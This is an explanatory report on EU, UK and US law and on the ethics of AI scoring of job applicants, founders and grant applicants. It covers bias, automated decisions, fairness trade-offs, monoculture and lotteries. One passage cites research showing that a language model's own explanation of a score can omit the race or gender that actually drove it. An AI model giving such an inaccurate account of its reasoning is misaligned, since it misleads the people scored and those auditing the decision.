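Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, such as a university that distributes scholarships. Since 2001, individuals have been able to sue under it only for intentional discrimination. Government agencies could still enforce their own rules against disparate impact, but the Justice Department repealed its rules in December 2025. Separate statutes cover age and disability discrimination in federally funded programmes, and sex discrimination in education.

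A university that scores scholarship applicants with AI could face fewer legal consequences than one that uses the same model to hire a research assistant. If the model gave lower scores to people with long career breaks, women rejected for the research job could demand that the university show the breaks mattered to the work, while women rejected for the scholarship would generally have to prove that the university meant to disadvantage them.

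## What do European Union and United Kingdom law allow?

Employers in the European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom may use AI to score applicants, but they face more rules than most American employers. The EU classes these systems as high-risk, but the resulting duties don't start until December 2027. Data protection law already applies in both places, and it also protects founders and people who never applied. Equality law in both places forbids treating people differently because of traits such as sex or race, even unintentionally.

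### Why the AI Act treats recruitment as high-risk

The AI Act, an EU regulation from 2024, bans a few uses of AI and imposes extra duties on those it lists as high-risk. These include systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, for example by filtering applications or evaluating candidates. *Recital 57* of the Act says such systems "may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination" against women, disabled people, ethnic minorities and others. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that recruitment is the main way into the labour market and that employers have more power and information than candidates.

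A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow task, such as checking a licence number against an official register. The provider must still register the system and document its reasoning, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. But no system that profiles people can be exempt, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work. A tool that scores candidates from their profiles does this, so it is high-risk even if a recruiter reviews every result.

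The European Commission gives a tool that searches professional sites and produces a shortlist as an example of a high-risk system. A tool that only organises CVs into a searchable database is exempt. But the Commission treats linked components as one system, so a vendor couldn't exempt a model that summarises profiles if another model scores the summaries.

The table shows the main duties.

| | Provider | Deployer |
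|---|---|---|
| Data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and check it for bias | Make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Records | Write technical documentation, keep it for ten years, and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assign trained people who have the authority to do so |
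| Notice | Give deployers instructions that cover accuracy and known risks | Tell applicants that the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them |

The Act sets no minimum impact ratio, and providers of recruitment tools can certify their own compliance without an outside auditor. A company that builds its tool on someone else's language model usually can't examine the model's training data, so it has to rely mostly on its own tests to find bias.

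The law is less clear about a recruiter who pastes sixty LinkedIn pages into a general chatbot. Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intended, and the chatbot's developer may not have intended it for hiring. But a company becomes the provider if it changes a general system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. An employer that built a regular screening procedure around a chatbot could therefore take on the provider's duties as well as its own, though it is uncertain whether a single prompt would be enough.

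### What changed in July 2026

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

A tool already on the market by then is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Vendors may find it hard to keep a design unchanged, because developers can retire language models at short notice. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. Facchini's finding that successor models treated founders differently than earlier models did is a good argument that it should.

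The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. Deployers and companies whose systems aren't high-risk can now do so too. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it afterwards.

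These conditions can complicate a bias audit. A paired-profile test uses invented names, so a company has to explain why it also needs real people's ethnicity. One good reason is that such a test can't measure the selection rates of real applicants. The ban on giving other parties access to the data could also make it hard to hire an outside auditor. The conditions don't restrict tests for sex or age bias, because sex and age aren't special categories. The new permission for deployers doesn't require them to run any tests.

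### Does the high-risk list cover founders and grant applicants?

The list has no item on investors or grants, so the answer depends on how broadly the other items are interpreted. The table gives the most likely interpretation.

| Decision | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A VC firm scores a company's founder | Probably not | Buying shares is neither recruitment nor credit |
| A bank assesses a company for a loan | No | The borrower is a company, even if its owner backs the loan |
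| A bank assesses a self-employed person's own finances for a loan | Probably | The list covers individuals' creditworthiness |
| A start-up programme picks individuals and pays them a stipend | Unclear | This resembles selecting someone for work |
| A funder scores research proposals | Probably not | The system judges a proposal, not a person |
| A public body scores students for scholarships | Unclear | A scholarship might count as an essential public benefit |

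The main reason the recruitment item might cover founder scores is that the heading above it includes "access to self-employment". The European Commission takes this to mean freelancers and others who depend on contracts or assignments for a living. An investor doesn't hire a founder to do a job, so founder scores probably fall outside the heading.

But the draft also warns that a system for judging tenders can become high-risk if it in effect evaluates the self-employed person instead of the proposal. A founder score evaluates the person, so if a court read "access to self-employment" broadly, a VC firm couldn't defend itself by saying it was only judging a business plan. The same reasoning could apply to a research funder whose model scores applicants' CVs, at least if the applicants are self-employed.

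Public benefits are on the list only if people need them to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living. The Commission's examples include housing and unemployment benefits, which are very different from a grant for a physics laboratory. Scholarships are harder to classify because the Act separately lists systems that decide who gets into a university, and a student who can't pay the fees may lose the place without a scholarship. A foundation that spends its own money isn't a public authority, so the item on public benefits wouldn't normally apply to it. The guidelines are still a draft, and courts don't have to follow them.

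### A fund scores a stranger

The GDPR applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Suppose a VC fund in Berlin buys Lena's LinkedIn data from a vendor, adds her GitHub activity and has a language model score her as a potential founder. She gets 41 out of 100, below the cut-off of 70, and nobody at the fund reads her profile. Her public profile is still personal data under the GDPR.

The fund first needs a lawful basis. Lena hasn't consented or asked for a contract, which leaves "legitimate interests". To rely on this basis, the fund must have a legitimate purpose, need her data to achieve it, and show that her interests don't outweigh its own. In 2024, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepted that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate. In that case, a Dutch tennis association had sold its members' details to sponsors, and the Court pointed out that the association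 could have asked the members first.

The outcome of the last step is uncertain for Lena. People publish LinkedIn pages partly so that strangers will read them, but they may not expect a fund to combine several sources into a lasting score. A fund that used only career data and soon deleted low scores would have a better case.

Because the fund did not get the data from Lena, it must normally tell her within a month what it holds, why, and where it got it. It can skip this if the effort would be disproportionate, but that is hard to argue when it could message her on LinkedIn. In 2019, Poland's regulator fined the data company Bisnode about €220,000 for putting a notice on its website instead of contacting millions of business owners it had found in public registers. A court later set the fine aside but agreed that Bisnode had to notify those still in business.

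The law on sensitive data is the least settled. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that a spouse's name can count as sensitive data because it can reveal someone's sexual orientation. If Lena's profile mentions that she volunteers at a mosque, the fund can argue that she made this public herself, which is one of the exceptions. But if a model infers her ethnicity from her languages and hobbies, she hasn't made that inference public. Tan and colleagues found that models can make such inferences almost perfectly. A strict reading of the ruling could therefore cover most detailed profiles, even if the fund never asks about ethnicity.

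Lena can ask for a copy of her data, including the score. She can also object to the scoring, and the fund must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. It is unlikely to have such grounds when it has already passed her over. Neither right helps her if the fund never tells her it has scored her.

### When is a score itself a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

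The leading case began when a bank refused a German woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it had weighted her data, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument and held that producing a score is itself a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

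The same reasoning applies to companies that sell profile scores to employers. If their customers reject nearly everyone with a low score, the vendor is making decisions under Article 22. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of banks almost always refusing applicants with low scores. It is therefore unclear whether Article 22 applies to the vendor when a score has less influence, such as when an employer interviews a third of its low scorers.

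When an employer runs its own system and nobody looks at applicants below the cut-off, those rejections are solely automated, even if people carefully review everyone above it. The effect on a job applicant probably counts as significant, since the GDPR gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The employer might still qualify for the contract exception, because European data protection authorities accept that automated sifting can be necessary when tens of thousands of people apply for a job. Applicants could then ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

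Lena's case is harder because she never asked the fund for money. A court might decide that being overlooked by one investor doesn't affect her significantly, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply. If the effect is significant, the fund can't rely on any of the article's exceptions, because Lena has no contract in prospect, she hasn't consented, and no general EU law authorises investors to make such decisions. The legality of automatically rejecting people who never applied may therefore depend on whether being overlooked counts as a significant effect, which the Court of Justice hasn't decided.

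### What explanation does the person get?

Someone subject to an Article 22 decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in a case where a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling. The explanation could include how far the result would have changed with different data. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, and Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that a detailed description of every step isn't either. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to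 a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

When a language model scores people, the easiest way to explain a score is to have the model write the explanation. But the Court requires the procedure and principles "actually applied", and Karvonen and Marks found that a model's explanation can leave out the race or gender that changed the decision. Such an explanation may not meet the ruling's requirement, even if it sounds clear.

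Rerunning the profile with one detail changed would be more reliable. The company could then tell an applicant, for example, that three more years of experience would raise her score from 41 to 58, but a different university wouldn't change it. This amounts to a small paired-profile test on a real person, so the company would need to repeat each run.

The AI Act will add a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, even when a human makes the final choice. This right covers only systems on the high-risk list, so Lena probably couldn't use it against the fund.

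### European equality law

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, which correspond roughly to disparate treatment and disparate impact, respectively. In employment, it covers discrimination based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation.

A claimant doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. If a model gives Danielle a lower score than Daniel because of her name, that is direct discrimination even if the employer didn't know. The employer generally can't justify it by showing that the model is accurate overall. A paired-profile test is therefore stronger evidence in Europe than in the United States, where the claimant also has to show intent.

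Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer has a legitimate aim and the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Europe has no four-fifths rule. Once the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it.

Secrecy can count against the employer. In a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss, the Court of Justice held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system is fair. In a 2012 case, it ruled that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a court could consider the employer's refusal to tell her. An employer that can't explain its model's scores could face the same difficulty.

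A preference for certain universities can also break the EU's rules on free movement. In *Angonese* (2000), an Italian bank accepted only a certificate issued in the province of Bolzano as proof that applicants spoke Italian and German. The Court of Justice held that this discriminated against people from elsewhere in the EU, because they could prove their language skills in other ways. An employer whose model marked down equivalent degrees from other EU countries might face a similar claim.

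Founders have some protection too. A 2010 directive on self-employed people bans sex discrimination in setting up or expanding a business, and the directives on race, age and other traits cover access to self-employment. It is uncertain whether these rules apply to an investor who refuses to buy shares, especially when the money would go to a company and not to a person. Even so, a woman denied funding because of a biased model has a better argument in the EU than under American federal law.

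### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 bans direct and indirect discrimination on much the same terms as EU law. A Supreme Court ruling, *Essop v Home Office* (2017), makes the Act particularly useful for challenging opaque models. Home Office staff had to pass a test to be eligible for promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of White candidates, and nobody knew why. The Court held that the claimants didn't need to explain the gap, only to show that the test had put their group, and them, at a disadvantage. Similarly, someone rejected by a language model wouldn't have to explain how the model works, but the employer could still try to justify the criterion.

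The Equality Act also covers anyone who provides a service to the public, free or paid. An earlier statute on sex discrimination gave grants, loans and finance as examples of such services. A grant programme or VC fund that invites applications could therefore be covered, though the argument is weaker for a fund that approaches only founders it has chosen.

Public funders have an additional duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. A public research funder that bought a scoring tool without testing it for bias could face the same criticism.

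UK data protection law used to match the EU's, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions from February 5, 2026. A company can now make significant decisions automatically on most lawful bases, including ordinary legitimate interests. It has to tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the rules still apply when a manager approves every rejection without reading the profiles.

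If Lena's fund were in London, it would no longer need her consent or a contract to reject her automatically. But the stricter rules still apply to decisions based even partly on special categories of data. If the fund's model processed a mention of her volunteering at a mosque, those rules might apply, so the fund has a good reason to remove such details first.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, audited companies that make AI recruitment tools and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Some collected far more data than they needed, including from social media and job-networking sites, and kept it indefinitely in databases of potential candidates without their knowledge. Some providers wrongly claimed to be only processing data on employers' behalf, which would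 have left employers with most of the legal responsibility. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part.

Other tools guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names. The regulator found that these guesses weren't accurate enough for monitoring bias, and that companies often made them without a lawful basis. Employers can instead ask applicants to provide the information voluntarily. British law allows employers to use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, but not to make decisions about individual applicants.

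## What ethical objections remain when a score is lawful?

A profile score can comply with the law and still be unfair. Reasonable standards of fairness conflict with one another, so whoever sets up the system has to decide which to give up. People can also object that they never agreed to be scored, that they can't correct a score they don't know exists, that every organisation using the same model may reject them, or that the score counts past advantage as merit. Each objection has a serious reply, but the objection about correcting scores is the hardest to answer.

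### Which standard of fairness?

Suppose an employer's model screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In the first group, 20% would do the job well, compared with 10% in the second. The table shows what happens if the model has the same precision in both groups (half the people it selects would do well) and the same detection rate (it selects 60% of those who would do well).

| | First group | Second group |
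|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would do well | 200 | 100 |
| Applicants selected | 240 | 120 |
| Selected applicants who would do well | 120 | 60 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |

The false-positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the model selects anyway. It is 120 out of 800 in the first group and 60 out of 900 in the second, so an unsuitable person from the first group is more than twice as likely to get through. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that explains the gap, where p is the base rate:

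false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and detection rate, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the model never selects an unsuitable person. Raising the second group's false-positive rate to 15% would increase the number of unsuitable people selected from 60 to 135 and reduce that group's precision to 31%.

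The formula came out of a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have a high-risk rating. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data had reoffended, compared with 39% of the White ones.

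Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three fairness conditions. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of success in both groups. People who would succeed should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who would not. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof also applies to human judges, so having recruiters score people instead wouldn't avoid the conflict.

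Each standard protects different people. Equal precision means a recruiter has no reason to discount one group's high scores, while equal detection rates protect capable applicants. Equal false-positive rates matter most when a high score leads to punishment, as with COMPAS. They matter less in hiring, where a false positive benefits the applicant. Equal selection rates protect a group's share of opportunities whatever its base rate. The example fails this standard badly, with an impact ratio of 0.5.

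A score that means the same thing for everyone can still miss a larger share of the capable people in one group than in another. Suppose 900 people from each of two groups apply, and a model labels 300 in the first group and 100 in the second as promising. In both groups, half of the promising applicants would do well, as would 5% of the others. The first group then has 180 capable people (20%) and the second has 90 (10%). Selecting everyone labeled promising finds 150 of the 180 (83%) but only 50 of the 90 (56%).

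Equal detection rates, meaning that the score selects the same share of capable people from each group, seem the best default for choosing whom to interview. An interview can catch a false positive, but nobody reviews a capable person who falls below the cut-off. Where the law forbids a separate cut-off for each group, the employer would have to equalize detection rates by using better evidence about applicants. To measure those rates, the employer also has to know who would do well. If its records count people as successful only when past recruiters liked them, a group's low success rate may itself be a result of prejudice.

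### Being ranked by strangers

Lena, whom the Berlin VC fund scored without her knowledge, may have posted her career history only so that former colleagues could find her. Publishing information for one purpose doesn't mean agreeing to every other use of it.

The fund can answer that people post professional profiles so that strangers will judge them. A recruiter needs no permission to read a public page and form an opinion. Asking for consent first could also hurt outsiders, because the people who signed up would mostly be those who already knew how investors search.

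This is a good defence of reading the page, but a weaker defence of using a model to infer more from it. Tan and colleagues found that models could infer ethnicity from languages and hobbies, which someone might list without meaning to reveal their ethnicity. The fund could meet much of this objection by using only career data and deleting low scores soon, which would also strengthen its legal case.

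Job applicants at least know that an employer will judge them, although their consent means little if every employer demands it. They have a separate complaint if the advert lists one set of criteria and the model scores them on another, because they relied on the advert when deciding to apply.

### Scores that nobody can correct

Suppose a data vendor merges the records of two people with the same name, and one of them appears to have left three jobs within a year. If she knew about the score and the facts behind it, she could point out the mistake. An explanation would also tell her what to improve, and having to give one might deter the employer from using improper reasons. She gets none of these benefits if nobody tells her the score exists.

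Employers can fairly reply that they have never explained most rejections. A recruiter who misreads a résumé in ten seconds leaves the applicant nothing to appeal against. Explanations also cost money and help people game the system. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) varied the wording, structure and polish of résumés while keeping the evidence of competence the same, and found that the models' screening decisions were unstable. An applicant who learned which style scored well could therefore gain an advantage without being any better at the job.

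Keeping the scoring criteria secret is a poor way to stop people from tailoring their profiles, because those who can pay for advice will learn the preferred style anyway. It would be better to fix the model so that it doesn't reward that style. The lack of an appeal against a hurried recruiter's decision doesn't justify denying one against a score, because the employer has a record of the score and can easily run the profile again.

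Telling people only their score would not help them much. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), the cut-off that best separated shortlistings from rejections ranged from 53 to 73, depending on the model, so a score of 60 could mean either. To challenge a result, a person needs to know the cut-off, which facts the system used and where those facts came from.

### The same rejection everywhere

A recruiter's mistake usually keeps someone out of one job, but if many employers use the same model, its mistake could keep that person out of all of those jobs. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who made this objection in 2022, argue that one employer doesn't wrong an applicant merely by using a senseless criterion. But shutting the same person out of much of the job market, they say, needs a justification that a senseless criterion can't provide.

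Sharing a model can also be bad for employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that take turns hiring the best remaining candidate. Each can use its own imperfect ranking or a shared one that is somewhat more accurate. They prove that both firms may rationally choose the shared ranking even though their two hires would be better on average if each had used its own. With a shared ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the same list and loses the benefit of a second, independent ranking. If the shared ranking is accurate enough, its accuracy outweighs this loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

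*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to measure repeated rejection across employers, using about 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022. All 156 employers used pymetrics, a vendor whose models scored people on how they played online games. The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average. They rejected 10% of the people who applied for four positions every time, and 4% of those who applied for ten. If the decisions had been unrelated, the average rate would imply roughly 3% and 0.02%.

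Bommasani and colleagues then looked at Kline and colleagues' experiment with fictitious applicants, in which repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the decisions were unrelated. Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so recruiters deciding independently would still reject some of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, and they acknowledge that this limits the finding.

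They also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But in a simulation where applicants applied more widely than they really had, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been unrelated, ten would have been enough.

Pymetrics' models were not language models, but language models have a similar problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. If 20 employers each chose one of these models at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest, about 20% of applicants would get no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the models also tended to depart from human ratings in the same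 way, and this tendency was stronger among the more accurate models. Language models still often disagree, however. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three of them gave differing verdicts on 39% of résumés.

Raghavan has since co-written the best reply, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which points out that sharing a model doesn't change the number of jobs. If three people apply to two firms with one vacancy each, one ends up without a job whichever models the firms use. With a shared ranking, the first firm's runner-up gets the second job, so one rejection doesn't lead to another. The paper adds that bias may be easier to find and fix in one shared model than in many.

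Simulations by Kim and colleagues support part of this reply. When all the firms used the same model, the people who found jobs got employers they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from. Applying widely also mattered less, which helps people who don't have time to apply everywhere. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when the firms ranked people at random.

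The reply is less convincing when places can stay empty, as when a VC firm meets nobody because no founder reached its cut-off. It also does little for a person the shared model misjudges. Pymetrics reused people's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone for that long. Letting people challenge a result or retake a test would answer much of this objection too.

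### Past advantage counted as merit

If two founders are equally able but only one raised her first money from her parents' friends, a model that awards points for earlier funding ranks her higher. If an investor backs her because of that ranking, the next model counts that investment too. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, discuss this kind of build-up of advantage as "patterned inequality".

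An employer can reply that it needs people who will do the work well, however they acquired their ability. A patient wants the more skilled surgeon, even if the surgeon's parents paid for her education. If another applicant had fewer chances to learn, the unfairness happened earlier, and schools and governments are better able to correct it.

That is a strong reply when the score measures ability, but whether an elite degree does so is unsettled. Past funding is an even more doubtful measure, because money helps a company survive and so makes the model's prediction come true. Grant-makers also have less excuse than employers, since many exist to give people opportunities they would otherwise lack. Grant-makers could judge what applicants achieved with the resources they had, though this requires personal information that some applicants would rather not give.

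### Is human selection any better?

Most of these objections also apply to hiring decisions made by people. Recruiters seldom explain a rejection, and in the experiments described earlier they favoured applicants with White-sounding names. Hiring through referrals excludes anyone who doesn't know an employee, and nobody records whom it excludes. A model can at least process every application. The positions in the pymetrics data attracted 2,404 applications on average, so a recruiter who spent five minutes on each application would need about 200 hours per position.

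A model is also easier to test than a recruiter. Gao and colleagues gave each model thousands of paired résumés, more than any recruiter would agree to review. This is an advantage only if someone runs the tests, looks at each job separately, and acts on the results. Across all positions, pymetrics' models passed Black applicants at 0.90 times the rate of White applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions individually, 10.6% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants.

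Past comparisons between people and algorithms have had mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which following an algorithm's advice led to better or less conventional hires, but also a study in which people with such advice discriminated more than people without it.

A convincing comparison would have the model and the recruiters it might replace assess the same applicants, including those whose profiles the recruiters would never have had time to read. It would use the employer's real cut-off and follow applicants to the final decision, because people choose among the candidates the model lets through. It would also have to measure how applicants later performed, including a random sample of those below the cut-off.

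That last step matters because equal treatment has little value if the model chooses badly. Castleman and colleagues found that many language models could not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate, and that models did not reliably decline to choose between equally qualified ones. If a model identified fewer capable people from some group than recruiters did, people in that group would gain nothing from having the model read their applications.

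### Should a lottery decide?

An organisation that can't tell its best applicants apart could draw lots among them. Jain and colleagues argue that fairness often requires some randomness. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a reason such as need or merit why fairness entitles someone to a good. A slightly weaker claim is still a claim, and giving the person a chance respects it. In a weighted lottery, stronger claims get better chances:

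chance = person's claim / sum of everyone's claims

In a weighted lottery for one place, three applicants with claims of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would have chances of 45%, 40% and 15%. A ranking would give the first applicant the place every time. If ten grant-makers each held a separate draw among the same three applicants, the second would have a 0.6% chance of missing all ten grants.

Jain and colleagues also argue that a strict ranking overstates how much anyone knows. For example, *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian study of research funding in which 59% of 620 funded projects would sometimes have missed out if different reviewers had judged them.

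Hedden and Raghavan doubt the argument from claims. They note that job candidates differ in merit, and they see no clear reason why someone with a weaker claim should get any chance at all. The argument from uncertainty also has a gap. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that if a funder knows the probabilities of different errors in its scores, some fixed rule does at least as well on average as any lottery. They defend randomness for funders that don't know these probabilities and want to guard against the worst case.

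Scores can be informative even among rejected work. Wang studied 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected, and compared ways of choosing a few more to accept. The papers with the highest average scores later earned more citations than a random selection would have. But the random selection drew on all the rejected papers, including the weakest, so the result is little evidence about lotteries among papers of nearly equal merit.

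The case for a lottery is stronger when the score predicts performance poorly, because an organisation then loses less performance by using one. Suppose it has room for 5% of its applicants and could either take the top 5% by score or draw lots among the top half. With bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.3 between score and performance, the top 5% would perform about 0.38 standard deviations better on average than applicants drawn by lot. With a correlation of 0.1, the difference would be only 0.13. If one group's scores are 0.2 standard deviations too low, the lottery also raises that group's impact ratio from about 0.65 to 0.84.

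Several research funders already award some grants by lottery. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has held a lottery that follows a first round of peer review, and Wang reports that its applicants favour the idea by about two to one. When everyone above a threshold enters the draw, an outstanding proposal can lose to a barely adequate one. Goldberg and colleagues explain that the Swiss National Science Foundation avoids this by funding the clear winners and drawing lots only among proposals too close to the funding line to separate.

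The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, introduced a lottery for its small grants in 2022. Assessors first check the quality of applications, and the roughly 60% that pass enter the draw. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100. Researchers of Asian heritage went from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of winners. Both shares rose by six points, which suggests that the lottery mainly changed who applied. The two-point gap between them must come from the quality check or from chance, because every application in the draw is equally likely to win.

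Different figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) suggest the lottery also changed who won. Non-White researchers' share of applications rose from 25% to 35%, and their share of grants from 19% to 34%. Neither set of figures has a comparison group, so other changes could explain part of the increase. The Academy's chief executive told the magazine that unsuccessful applicants liked being able to tell their universities they had passed the quality check and lost only in the draw.

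Lotteries also help funders learn what effect their funding has. Because chance decides who wins, a funder can compare winners with similar people who lost. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues made this comparison with 88 researchers in New Zealand.

If an AI score sets the threshold for entering a lottery, anyone the model wrongly places below it still has no chance, so the model still needs testing. A lottery makes most sense for interviews and small grants, among people whose scores are too close to separate. When a bad choice could endanger others, as in hiring a surgeon, the employer should instead gather more evidence about the leading candidates.
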